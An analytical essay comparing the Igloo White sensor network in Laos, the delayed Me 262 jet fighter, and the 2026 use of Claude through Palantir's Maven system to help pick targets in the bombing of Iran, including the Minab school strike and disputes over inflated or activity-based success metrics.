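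The trucks were using the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies through Laos to South Vietnam. Laos was neutral, and the United States would not send large numbers of ground troops there. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, estimates that the trail may eventually have totaled 12,000 miles, far more than the Americans had mapped.

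### McNamara's barrier

In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a line of barbed wire and mines across Vietnam and Laos as an alternative to the bombing of North Vietnam, which he thought had failed. According to Correll's *Igloo White* (2004), an article in *Air Force Magazine*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that clearing and holding the ground would take six or seven divisions and that building the line would take up to four years. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, liked the idea anyway and asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists, to study it that summer.

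The Jasons proposed to replace most of the soldiers with sensors and aircraft. They expected to use parts that were available or nearly so, and to have the barrier working about a year after approval. They put the cost at perhaps $800 million, not counting aircraft. They warned that the North Vietnamese might trick the sensors, bring up anti-aircraft guns and find routes without sensors.

On 15 September 1966, without waiting for the chiefs to comment on the study, McNamara put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of the barrier and gave him a year to get it working. In January 1967 the White House gave the project the "highest national priority" for spending. Starbird's staff could get almost anything they asked for, and they considered some odd ideas, such as training pigeons to carry explosives onto trucks. The truck-detecting part of the barrier began operating in Laos on 1 December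 1967, only 11 weeks after the original deadline.

The part of the network in Vietnam did much worse than the part in Laos. The Marines began building strongpoints just south of the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam, but North Vietnamese artillery had stopped the work by early 1968. The part in Laos survived and became known as Igloo White.

Gatlin (1968) writes in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, a secret Air Force report, that the rush to meet McNamara's deadlines used up time that would normally have gone to designing and testing equipment and training staff. By the end of March 1968, no type of sensor had worked satisfactorily in combat. The acoustic sensors lasted six or seven days on average instead of ten. One ran for 55 days, which was also a problem because it occupied one of the network's 837 radio codes the whole time.

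The plan for detecting soldiers depended on "gravel", aspirin-sized mines that would explode underfoot and make a noise for acoustic sensors to pick up. The damp climate ruined the explosive. Colonel Roland McCoskrie, who commanded an air wing in Thailand, drove a staff car over some mines that had been lying outdoors, and none exploded. Leaving some gravel in the rain before sending it to Asia would probably have revealed the fault.

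### From a vibration to an air strike

The network turned a vibration in the ground into an air strike in five steps.

1. Aircraft dropped a string of four to eight sensors along a road. The most common type was seismic. It buried its nose in the soil, left an antenna disguised as a plant above ground, and picked up the vibration of passing vehicles. Acoustic sensors carried microphones, and many hung in the trees by their parachutes.
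2. Each sensor transmitted its own radio code. The signal was too weak to reach Thailand, so a converted airliner, the EC-121, circled overhead and relayed it.
3. A computer at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, printed a new sheet every five minutes. The sheet listed when each sensor had been active over the previous 50 minutes.
4. An assessment officer looked for sensors that had gone off one after another. He divided the distance between two sensors by the time between their signals to get a speed, and estimated the number of vehicles from how long each sensor stayed active.
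5. The officer passed the convoy's predicted position to a flying command post. Controllers there could send a forward air controller, a pilot who finds targets for other aircraft, to look for the trucks and direct an attack.

In Gatlin's example, an officer inferred that five trucks were heading north at 17 kilometres an hour. Such a convoy would travel about 1.4 kilometres between printouts, so he had to know the road well to predict its position. He also had to know where the sensors were, but in the first months navy aircraft dropped them an average of 262 to 715 metres short of or past their targets, depending on the fortnight. Thunder, gunfire and animals also set off the sensors, and Correll says frogs were a particular problem.

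Sensors also needed constant replacement. *Igloo White*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, reports that aircraft dropped more than 20,000 in Laos and that 80% worked after landing. But they soon ran down. Of the 886 dropped in the truck-detecting area by 23 March 1968, only 177 were still active.

Crews flew some later strikes without a forward air controller. In a technique called Commando Bolt, they used loran, a radio navigation system, to fly to a position near the sensors and bomb it. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that crews making strikes from sensor data never saw the trucks, so they used weapons that covered a whole area. They could attack through cloud and darkness, but they had little idea what they had hit. The Air Force's General Slay later doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

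### Khe Sanh

On 20 January 1968 the Air Force began testing sensors against soldiers on the trail. The next day it started moving the effort to Khe Sanh, a Marine base in the north-west corner of South Vietnam that North Vietnamese troops had surrounded. The move cut short the only trial that could have shown how well sensors detected men on foot in Laos.

The sensors worked well at Khe Sanh. By 24 March they had produced 2,406 possible targets, and the centre at Nakhon Phanom had passed nearly all of them to the Marines. Aircraft struck 471. The Marines confirmed firing artillery at 136 and probably fired at many more without reporting it. One night, sensors detected a force approaching a hilltop outpost, and artillery broke up the attack. Another part of the same force apparently crossed ground without sensors and stormed a different position, which the defenders held only after savage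 fighting. This was only one night, but a battle is unlikely to offer a better comparison of defence with and without sensors.

Colonel David Lownds, the Marine commander, called the sensors "a valuable tool", though not a cure for every problem of defence. They took the place of outposts he would otherwise have had to man. The sensors suited his situation because the enemy had massed around a small target with few approaches, and Lownds's guns were ready to fire.

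The Marines could also check some of the sensor readings themselves. If sensors indicated an attack on a hill, the men on it would soon know whether one came. A quiet night was harder to interpret, since the shells might have stopped an attack or there might never have been one. The sensors could not measure what the shelling did to the enemy, as Seymour Deitchman, a Pentagon research official who had taken part in the Jason study, pointed out, but the Marines could tell without a body count that they still held the hill.

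### Reports that nobody could confirm

In Laos, the centre sent out about 1,200 reports of trucks during January 1968. Forward air controllers confirmed about 80 of them, or a little over 6%. The others were not necessarily false. In 374 cases, the stated reason was that nobody could see a target. In most of the rest, nobody had looked, because of cloud, because no controller was free, or because aircraft were already attacking something else in the area. Leaving out the cases where nobody looked, controllers confirmed about 17%. Some of the convoys that controllers looked for but didn't see may have been under the trees or turned off the road before the aircraft arrived.

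In Gatlin's report, every assessment officer who was asked wanted more feedback. Each sensor and each stretch of road had its own quirks, and an officer could learn them only by finding out which of his reports had been right, so a hundred more confirmed or refuted reports would have helped him far more than another year in the job. Officers seldom got this feedback, which made them less willing to report targets and less confident in the ones they reported.

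The sensors were also hard to judge that winter because the trail was so busy. Trucks drove with their headlights on, and pilots could already see more of them than the available aircraft could attack. Gatlin calls the sensors "almost redundant" for finding trucks under those conditions.

### How the Air Force counted

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968 and concentrated on the trail. The Air Force ran a series of campaigns there called Commando Hunt and bombed most heavily in the dry season, when the roads were firm. Nalty reports the claims of the Seventh Air Force, which directed the campaigns.

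| Dry season | Trucks claimed | Share of supplies entering Laos thought to have reached South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 4,356 destroyed, 1,653 damaged | 18% |
| 1969–70 | 6,428 destroyed, 3,604 damaged | 29% |
| 1970–71 | 20,926 destroyed or damaged | 12% |

The four-season total of 46,000 implies roughly 10,000 more in 1971–72.

Analysts calculated the supplies destroyed by assigning a set tonnage to each reported event. In 1968–69 a destroyed truck counted as 2.09 tons of cargo and a damaged one as 0.52 tons. At those rates, the truck claims for that season come to almost 10,000 tons. The following year a truck going south counted as one ton and a truck going north as nothing. The 1968–69 claims would have come to less than half as much under that rule.

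On 24 March 1970, the estimated weight of supplies destroyed per secondary explosion, a blast that suggests a bomb has set off fuel or ammunition, rose from 750 pounds to 1,000. Crews reported 21,552 such explosions at depots and truck parks that season, which equals about 8,100 tons at the lower weight or about 10,800 at the higher. By comparison, analysts believed that 18,976 tons had reached South Vietnam.

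Analysts estimated enemy deaths in a similar way. They assumed air strikes killed 5% of the soldiers on the trail, added a figure calculated from the number and type of bombs, and arrived at 20,723 deaths for 1968–69. Nalty, though writing for the service that made the claims, calls this "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics".

The Air Force tried to check its claims. In the 1969–70 dry season it sent reconnaissance aircraft at dawn to photograph places where crews had reported destroying trucks. In the first six weeks the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 claims, but the Air Force did not reduce its total. Wrecks may have been missing because the North Vietnamese dragged them into the forest, because cloud delayed the flight by a day, or because crews had reported the wrong position. Standard maps of the area contained errors of several thousand metres. These explanations are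 reasonable, but there would also be no wreck if the truck had never been hit.

The Air Force later tried to check its claims with videotape from the AC-130, a transport aircraft fitted with guns, night cameras and infrared sensors. These gunships accounted for more than half of the trucks claimed in 1970–71. Fires and explosions obscured the footage, and interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits. Even a truck that was hit might be back on the road in a week.

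The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a few observers on the ground, small teams of Laotians who watched the roads and sometimes found things that nobody else could. In August 1969 one team came across 52 camouflaged trucks but could not locate them on the Air Force's charts. The CIA sent the team back with explosives, and aircraft used the burning trucks to guide their attacks. On another occasion, a patrol visited a headquarters after heavy bombing and discovered that most of the staff had left before the aircraft arrived. But the teams could not roam the trail counting wrecks. Air Force planners preferred sensors to the teams because nobody could bomb an area while a team was in it.

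### What the North Vietnamese did

The Jasons had predicted the enemy's response fairly well. The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and drove animals along the trail to set off others. They hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool a device that detected human sweat. A North Vietnamese general said his side could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the object fell more slowly than a bomb.

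To place a string of sensors accurately, a pilot had to fly low, straight and level past anti-aircraft guns. In February 1971 the Air Force temporarily stopped dropping sensors within eight miles of Mu Gia Pass and three and a half miles of Ban Karai Pass, two of the main entrances to the trail. It therefore could not replace its sensors in some of the places where it most needed them.

Building roads was probably the most effective countermeasure. Even at the height of the bombing, the North Vietnamese added a mile or two a day, much of it under trees or trellises covered with fresh branches. They also floated drums of fuel down rivers and laid pipelines. A sensor can monitor only the road beside it, so the Americans had to find a route before they could measure its traffic. An analyst who saw fewer trucks on the known roads could not tell whether the enemy was sending less or had moved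 to other routes.

### The argument over results

Few people outside the Seventh Air Force accepted its figures as they stood. Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that even Air Force officers generally discounted them by about 30%. The previous year's claim also exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy in Laos believed were in all of North Vietnam. Correll writes that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, used a formula that arbitrarily discounted pilots' claims by 75%, which would reduce 46,000 trucks to 11,500. The Defense Intelligence Agency's use of this formula is puzzling, since Nalty describes the agency as generally supporting the Air Force's methods.

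The 75% discount was no better founded than the claims, because nobody had an independent count to base it on. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark partly defends the original numbers, having found a rough correspondence between the trucks North Vietnam imported and those the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. But Nalty puts imports at fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970, which fits the early claims much better than the 20,926 claimed for 1970–71.

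The CIA called the exercise a "numbers game" and argued that the only useful measure was what the enemy could do in South Vietnam, where he still fought when he chose. Officials who doubted the campaign thought he needed only 10 to 15 truckloads of supplies a day to keep the war going. In January 1969 the Air Force put the need at 43 tons a day, yet by its own estimate about 105 tons a day got through in the 1969–70 dry season. Its analysts believed that the enemy also had to draw on stockpiles that season, so the estimate of what he needed was evidently as uncertain as the estimate of what got through.

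Some Air Force commanders also distrusted the truck count. General David Jones, who helped run the first campaign, said that "we could have been 100 percent successful and killed zero trucks", since the aim was to keep supplies out of South Vietnam. He thought the campaign had done this well enough to prevent a repeat in 1969 of the previous year's nationwide Tet offensive. Communist troops in some districts were hungry that year. But they had also lost tens of thousands of men and used a great deal of ammunition during Tet, so the bombing may not have been the main reason there was no second offensive.

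George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, defended its model of enemy supplies as careful work that drew on captured documents and intercepted messages. But he also said, looking back, that air power could impede "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. That is hard to reconcile with his headquarters' report that only 18% of supplies had got through, even allowing for what the enemy stored or consumed on the way.

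The White House had its own reason to believe the favourable figures. In early 1969 President Nixon was about to start withdrawing American troops and needed the bombing to protect the withdrawal. When Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, asked officials how well the bombing was working, the CIA, the State Department and McNamara's former office were pessimistic, but Kissinger sided with the military commands, which were hopeful.

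The network cost $1.68 billion to set up, about twice the Jasons' estimate. Laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications added $450 million, and operating expenses came to about $200 million a year. By the spring of 1972 the total was about $3 billion, or roughly $65,000 for each truck claimed. Applying the 75% discount to the claims raises that to about $260,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the bombing flights or of the more than 150 aircraft that anti-aircraft gunners shot down. North Vietnam's allies, mainly the Soviet Union and China, paid for the replacement trucks. The Air Force did lose less than a third as many aircraft in this campaign as in the earlier bombing of North Vietnam, which had also failed to stop the supplies.

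### The 1972 offensive

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Some of the tanks had come down the trail undetected. Correll reports that the sensors had recorded a large drop in truck traffic after January.

General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, asked how his staff had missed so much. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, replied in May that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error". He blamed his colleagues' assumption that the network covered most of the routes, not the sensors. It had covered only the roads they knew about. Good coverage would have needed many more sensors, more people to read them and far more scouting on the ground, and he thought the loss of life and the expense would have been prohibitive.

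Time to fix is hard to measure for this fault. The fault probably affected the estimates from the start, but its extent became clear only when an enemy army appeared more than four years later. Longer testing in Florida would not have revealed it, but a trial in friendly jungle might have, if one team had driven a known number of trucks along roads it chose and another had tried to count them with sensors.

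Despite the invasion, the campaign's defenders can argue that the bombing delayed the attack or made it weaker. General William Momyer, a former head of the Seventh Air Force, took the absence of a large offensive in the spring of 1971 as proof of success. Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analysed operations for the Seventh Air Force, suggested that North Vietnam may have attacked in 1972 because the bombing had left its stocks so low that it could not wait. Either explanation may be right. But if a quiet spring and an invasion are both taken as evidence that the bombing worked, it is hard to imagine what would have shown that it failed. Nalty concludes that the campaign changed the timing of North Vietnam's operations but did not weaken its resolve.

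### Sensors after Vietnam

The Air Force shipped the large computer centre's machines home, and the centre had no direct successor. Smaller sensor fields lasted longer. During the war the Army, Navy and Marines had planted these from the demilitarized zone to the Mekong Delta, often to protect bases such as Khe Sanh. In the 1980s the US Army adopted REMBASS, a portable set of ground sensors that soldiers placed by hand and monitored from nearby.

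Nalty thinks sensors would do better in open country such as the Sinai desert, where there are few places to hide a road. American monitors used them there from 1976 to watch two mountain passes between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. When a sensor went off, staff at a watch station could look out and see what was coming.

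## Whether an earlier start would have mattered: jet aircraft

The Messerschmitt Me 262, Germany's jet fighter, was faster than anything the Allies had. It could reach about 540 miles an hour, roughly 100 more than the American P-51 Mustang, and carried four 30 mm cannon. It entered combat only in the summer of 1944, less than a year before Germany surrendered. People who think militaries field new weapons too slowly often cite it as a decisive weapon that Hitler wasted by delaying it.

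The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), an official American study of the air war, states that Hitler delayed production of the jet fighter with an "ill-timed order" to turn it into a fighter-bomber. The report judged that if Germany's 1,400 jets had been available six months earlier, with good pilots, they would have sharply increased Allied losses but might not have changed the course of the war.

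Hermione Giffard, a historian of the jet engine, argues in Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024) that the Me 262's fame as a "wonder weapon" owes a good deal to the years after the war, when Allied officials were recruiting German engineers and had reason to describe what they were getting as very important.

### Why the engines failed

In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes air into combustion chambers, where burning fuel heats it. The hot gas turns a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine blades sit in very hot gas while spinning thousands of times a minute, which pulls them outwards. Hot metal under that pull slowly stretches and eventually breaks.

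Alloys rich in nickel resist this best. British engineers used one that was about half nickel, but Germany was short of nickel, chromium and other metals that help steel withstand heat, and its submarine programme had priority for them. According to Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, the turbine blades of the Me 262's engine, the Junkers Jumo 004, at first contained 30% nickel and later none. Junkers made the combustion chambers of ordinary steel with an aluminium coating, and cooled the hollow blades with air from the compressor.

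The Me 262's engines lasted only 10 to 25 hours in service, according to the aviation historian Walter Boyne in *Goering's Big Bungle* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008). The plane could stay up for 50 to 90 minutes, so mechanics might have to change its engines after a dozen flights. In 1942 the Germans still expected a piston engine to run for 100 hours between overhauls. Russell, reviewing Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, gives 150 hours for Britain's Welland jet engine.

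A pilot could also ruin the engine by moving the throttle too fast. Extra fuel reached the combustion chambers before the compressor could supply enough air. The temperature then rose and damaged the blades, or the disturbed airflow put out the flame (a flame-out). The engine was also slow to regain power. A pilot who had throttled back to land could rarely abort the landing, because he might hit the ground before he had enough speed to climb away.

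Some faults had nothing to do with scarce metal. In late 1943 turbine blades began breaking, and the Junkers engineers looked for flaws in the material. That December Max Bentele, a vibration specialist from a rival company, found that the blades had a natural frequency within the engine's running range. At certain speeds, each push from the gas added to the vibration from the one before. Junkers shortened the blades by a millimetre, tapered them more and lowered the engine's top speed from 9,000 to 8,700 revolutions a minute.

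Giffard calls the German jets cheap, inferior substitutes for piston engines. Budrass, a historian of the German aircraft industry, strongly disagrees, partly because few German fighters survived long enough to need a durable engine. In 1942 a Messerschmitt Bf 109 on the Eastern Front lasted an average of 65 flying hours before it was lost or wrecked, and a Focke-Wulf Fw 190 in the west lasted 25. An engine built to run for 100 hours would usually have been destroyed with its aircraft before it wore out.

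This is a good defence of a 25-hour engine, but not of one that might fail after ten hours. Budrass also writes that units had more than enough spare engines. That is hard to reconcile with Bradsher (2014), *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944*, a US National Archives article, which reports that some jets stood idle until replacement engines arrived. Russell adds that, by Giffard's account, poor quality kept about a third of the engines from ever entering service.

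### Hitler's order or the engines

The dates help to separate the two explanations for the delay:

- **25 May 1943:** Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production for the Luftwaffe, decided to mass-produce the engine.
- **5 December 1943:** Hitler asked for jet fighter-bombers to be ready by the spring.
- **April 1944:** The Luftwaffe received its first 13 or 16 production Me 262s.
- **May 1944:** Hitler learned that none of them could carry bombs and flew into a rage.
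- **8 June 1944:** He ordered that the first production aircraft be bombers only. The engine went into full production that month.
- **Early November 1944:** He agreed to let the factories build the Me 262 as a fighter.

Junkers made 234 production engines in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third. Each aircraft needed two, so the second-quarter engines could have equipped at most 117 aircraft, with no spares. Hitler's order therefore can't explain why Germany had no jet force before the summer of 1944.

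The order could still have affected how the Luftwaffe used the jets it then received. Bradsher gives the monthly output:

| 1944 | Built as bombers | Built as fighters |
|---|---|---|
| June | 28 | 0 |
| July | 59 | 0 |
| August | 15 | 5 |
| September | 72 | 19 |
| October | 65 | 52 |
| November | 0 | 101 |
| December | 0 | 124 or 125 |

From June to October, 239 of 315 jets, about three-quarters, were bombers. However, Defense Media Network's *The Messerschmitt Me 262 Jet Fighter* puts the number converted at only a few dozen and reports that Luftwaffe leaders did their best to ignore the order. Some aircraft that the factories counted as bombers may have differed little from fighters.

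Estimates of the delay vary just as widely. Bradsher puts it at six months, while a reader's comment beneath the article puts it at less than one month. Six months is plausible as the period when most new jets went to bomber units, but it is too long for a delay in building them. The fighter pilots would have needed some of that time for training anyway.

Nearly every German general and manufacturer the survey's staff questioned claimed that the order had appalled them. It may have, but they were prisoners or defeated men explaining a failure, and Hitler was dead and could not contradict them. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was among them, though in 1944 he had forbidden his officers even to call the aircraft a fighter.

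Hitler's idea made some sense. He wanted fast bombers to get through the Allied fighters and pin down the invading troops on the beaches for the first few hours, even if the bombs missed. But the jet bombers also came too late, since the Allies landed on 6 June and the first ones were not ready until August. Nine set out for an airfield near Reims, and only five arrived. In early trials of level bombing, bombs often fell a mile from the target.

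Boyne blames an earlier decision by Göring, who halted jet engine development in February 1940 because he expected the war to end by 1941. That left about 35 engineers on the work. Boyne thinks that giving engines and metals top priority then might have produced jet fighters in 1943. But Budrass shows that Heinkel alone had 295 people on its jet project by April 1941, so the programme can't have stayed that small for long. More engineers might have found the vibration fault sooner, but they could not have fixed the nickel shortage.

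### The jets in combat

The first jet fighter unit to go into regular action was a trial unit under Major Walter Nowotny, a leading fighter pilot from the Eastern Front. In early October 1944 it moved to two airfields near Osnabrück, on the American bombers' route. Nowotny soon saw that his pilots needed much more training, but his superiors insisted that he start operations at once. The unit managed three or four sorties a day.

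By the end of October the unit had gone from 30 serviceable jets to three, mostly because of technical trouble and pilots' mistakes. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, it lost six jets in combat and nine in accidents during its first month, and its pilots averaged less than ten hours' experience in the jet. Accounts of how many Allied aircraft it shot down range from 19 to 50, but these are mainly pilots' claims, so even the lower figure may be too high.

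On 8 November Nowotny reported an engine failure during a fight and died when his jet came down. American fighters had learned to wait near the airfields, where the jets were slow and could not accelerate quickly. A group of piston-engined Fw 190s had to guard the jets during take-off and landing. After Nowotny's death, the Luftwaffe withdrew the unit for more training.

Johannes Steinhoff, who formed a larger jet wing that winter, needed six weeks before his pilots could begin proper formation training. He had barely enough fuel to give them the minimum flying hours. Some jets ran off the end of the runway when their brakes failed, and others were damaged in forced landings. Bradsher estimates that only about 40 of the Me 262 fighters built in the last three months of 1944 saw combat.

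Germany built roughly 1,400 Me 262s, but only about 300 reached combat, and far fewer flew at any one time. On 18 March 1945, 37 of them attacked 1,221 American bombers with 632 escorts, shooting down 12 bombers and a fighter and losing three jets. That was an excellent exchange for the Germans, but the Americans lost only 1% of the bombers. On 10 April, about 60 jets met more than 1,000 Allied aircraft and shot down 27, while the Luftwaffe lost 31 jets.

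The result in March was much better than Nowotny's, which suggests that the extra training was worthwhile. However, some of the jets now carried rockets that could bring down a bomber from beyond the range of its guns, and these may explain part of the improvement.

### The Meteor and the YP-80

Britain's first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, entered service in the same summer as the Me 262. The RAF first used it against V-1 flying bombs over southern England. V-1s could not shoot back, and a pilot whose engine failed would come down in friendly territory, where engineers could examine the wreck. When one pilot's guns jammed on 4 August 1944, he tipped a V-1 over with his wingtip. The Meteor squadron destroyed just over a dozen V-1s, a tiny share of the total.

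In early 1945 the RAF sent some Meteors to Belgium but at first barred them from flying over enemy territory, in case the Germans captured one. The Meteors attacked ground targets later that spring, but they never fought an Me 262.

Around the end of 1944, the United States sent four YP-80s, trial versions of its own jet fighter, to Europe, two to England and two to Italy. On 28 January 1945, one of those in England caught fire in the air after part of its tailpipe failed, and the crash killed its pilot, Major Frederic Borsodi. The two in Italy flew a few sorties but met no enemy aircraft. The deployment exposed the tailpipe fault, though it might have appeared just as soon at home.

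The Allies could be cautious because their piston-engined fighters were already winning, so the monthly gain from a working weapon (b in the fielding rule) was small for them. It was large for Germany, which was losing pilots to Allied fighters every week in its existing aircraft. Germany may therefore have been sensible to send unreliable jets into battle, and the Allies to hold theirs back. Germany's clearer mistake was sending Nowotny's pilots into combat before they had learned to fly the jets.

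Secrecy was a weaker reason for caution. The Germans already had jets, and although they could have studied the alloy in a captured Welland, they lacked the nickel to make it in quantity.

### What jets in 1943 could have done

In 1943 Germany still had fuel and many more experienced pilots than it did later, and American raids were much smaller. But its piston-engined fighters were already inflicting heavy losses on some of those raids. On 14 October 1943 the Americans sent 228 bombers to Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their escorts, and lost 62. They then suspended such deep raids. Jets could have added to those losses, but Germany did not need them to stop the raids.

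The jets would have been most useful a few months later. Long-range P-51s began to arrive in December 1943 and escorted the bombers deep into Germany. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944. By April the Americans outnumbered Germany's conventional fighters by six or eight to one, according to another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A large jet force with trained pilots might have prolonged this air battle and perhaps made the invasion of France riskier.

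On 18 March 1945, the Luftwaffe shot down about one bomber for every three jets it sent up. At that rate, it would have needed some 190 jets in the air to match the 62 bombers lost over Schweinfurt. If half its jets were serviceable on a given day, it would have needed 380, with 760 engines and many spares. Junkers' engine production did not reach that total until the third quarter of 1944. The estimate rests on one unusually good day, but the jets might have had an easier time in early 1944 because they would have faced fewer escorts than in 1945.

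The Luftwaffe was shorter of pilots than of aircraft. Adolf Galland, who oversaw its fighters, told an armaments conference in April 1944 that it had lost more than 1,000 flying personnel in four months of daylight fighting. He said he would rather have one Me 262 than five Bf 109s. The pilot shortage is a strong argument for the jet, because a better aircraft makes each surviving pilot more effective, but only if pilots can be trained on it without being killed by engine failures.

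Fuel would have become a serious limit after May 1944, when the Allies began bombing the plants that made it from coal. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Me 262 could burn diesel and other fuels that were easier to make, but the same plants supplied much of those too, and their total output fell by more than 90%. Student pilots also needed petrol to train on ordinary aircraft before they moved on to jets. The strongest case for an earlier start is that the shortage might have been less severe if jets had been able to defend the plants that spring, but this would have required hundreds of jets before Junkers could supply the engines.

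The Allies would also have responded. In September 1944 an American raid on Augsburg and the nearby airfield at Lechfeld destroyed 60 Me 262s on the ground. Budrass argues that Britain's jet programme gained momentum only after the Allies had met German jets, so an earlier Me 262 might well have led Britain to field the Meteor sooner. Britain had built only 745 jet engines by the end of the war, compared with nearly 6,500 in Germany, but it had the nickel and the skilled firms to make many more.

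### The same resources in proven fighters

Germany would have gained little in 1944 by building more piston-engined fighters instead. Its factories delivered 3,375 fighters that September, yet only a minority of the year's new aircraft seem to have reached combat. The survey's staff could not work out what had happened to the rest, but suggested losses on the ground or in transit, shortages of fuel and pilots, and inflated production figures. A contributor to the online forum discussion *Me 262 a waste of resources?* also argues, using Luftwaffe strength returns, that a lack of piston-engined fighters did not make the Luftwaffe ineffective against bombers.

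Jet engines were also quick to build. Russell, drawing on Giffard, gives 700 hours of work for a Jumo 004 and 3,000 for a piston engine, though BMW had cut the time for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war. The two engines of an Me 262 therefore took about as much labour as one of these BMW engines. By then Junkers had workers to spare, because the government had cancelled its bomber contracts. Junkers also used large numbers of slave workers to make the jet engines, and thousands of prisoners died building Germany's underground factories.

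Trading other fighters for jets would have been a much worse exchange in 1943. Bombing had cut deliveries of the Bf 109 from 725 in July to 357 in December, and converting Junkers to jets meant a large drop in its output while workers learned to make the new engine. Hitler asked Milch that year not to give up too many other fighters for the Me 262. Kuo describes this danger of weakening proven forces to build up a new one. Germany would have given up the kind of fighters that shot down American bombers over Schweinfurt that October.

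## How frontier AI compares with the earlier machines

The US military first used frontier AI on a large scale to help choose targets in the bombing of Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command produced about 1,000 targets this way in the first 24 hours, at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

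Like the truck claims in Laos, these figures measure activity rather than results. O'Connor writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Central Command had reportedly almost run out of designated targets by July, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

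### What Claude did and what people checked

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a target moves through the platform:

1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
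3. Analysts review the labels.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time.
5. An operator orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through drones or other sensors.

Claude powered the language tools, which let staff ask questions about documents in plain English, search thousands of detections for patterns and draft possible courses of action. Accounts differ on whether it also chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that it "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ little in practice, since a ranked list of points of interest is close to a target list once an officer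 approves it.

Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the tools produced in Iran, though it did disclose how heavily people used them. Use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. A heavy individual user might get through 250,000 a day, so the peak equals the use of about 80,000 such people.

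Analysts remain responsible for checking Maven's labels, and CSIS writes that the platform speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". The evidence for the speed is good. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS offers no comparable figure for errors. Feldstein calls the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small". A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The Pentagon has not published the review time or the share of suggestions that reviewers rejected.

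### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 182.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images described by Air Force Times show a wall between the two by 2016. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officers at Central Command later used the old data to work out coordinates for the strike and, Just Security reports, did not check that it was still current.

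The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same view from its own sources. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. Developpez.com's *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* relays that report, but its headline overstates the findings by naming Palantir's AI as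 the origin of the strike. A Chinese summary of the American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes the over-reliance as some Central Command staff expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

These accounts are compatible. The investigators reportedly tied the strike to people's reliance on an AI platform, but nobody has publicly tied it to a false statement by Claude or a wrong label from a vision model. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether the school was among the targets Claude helped produce.

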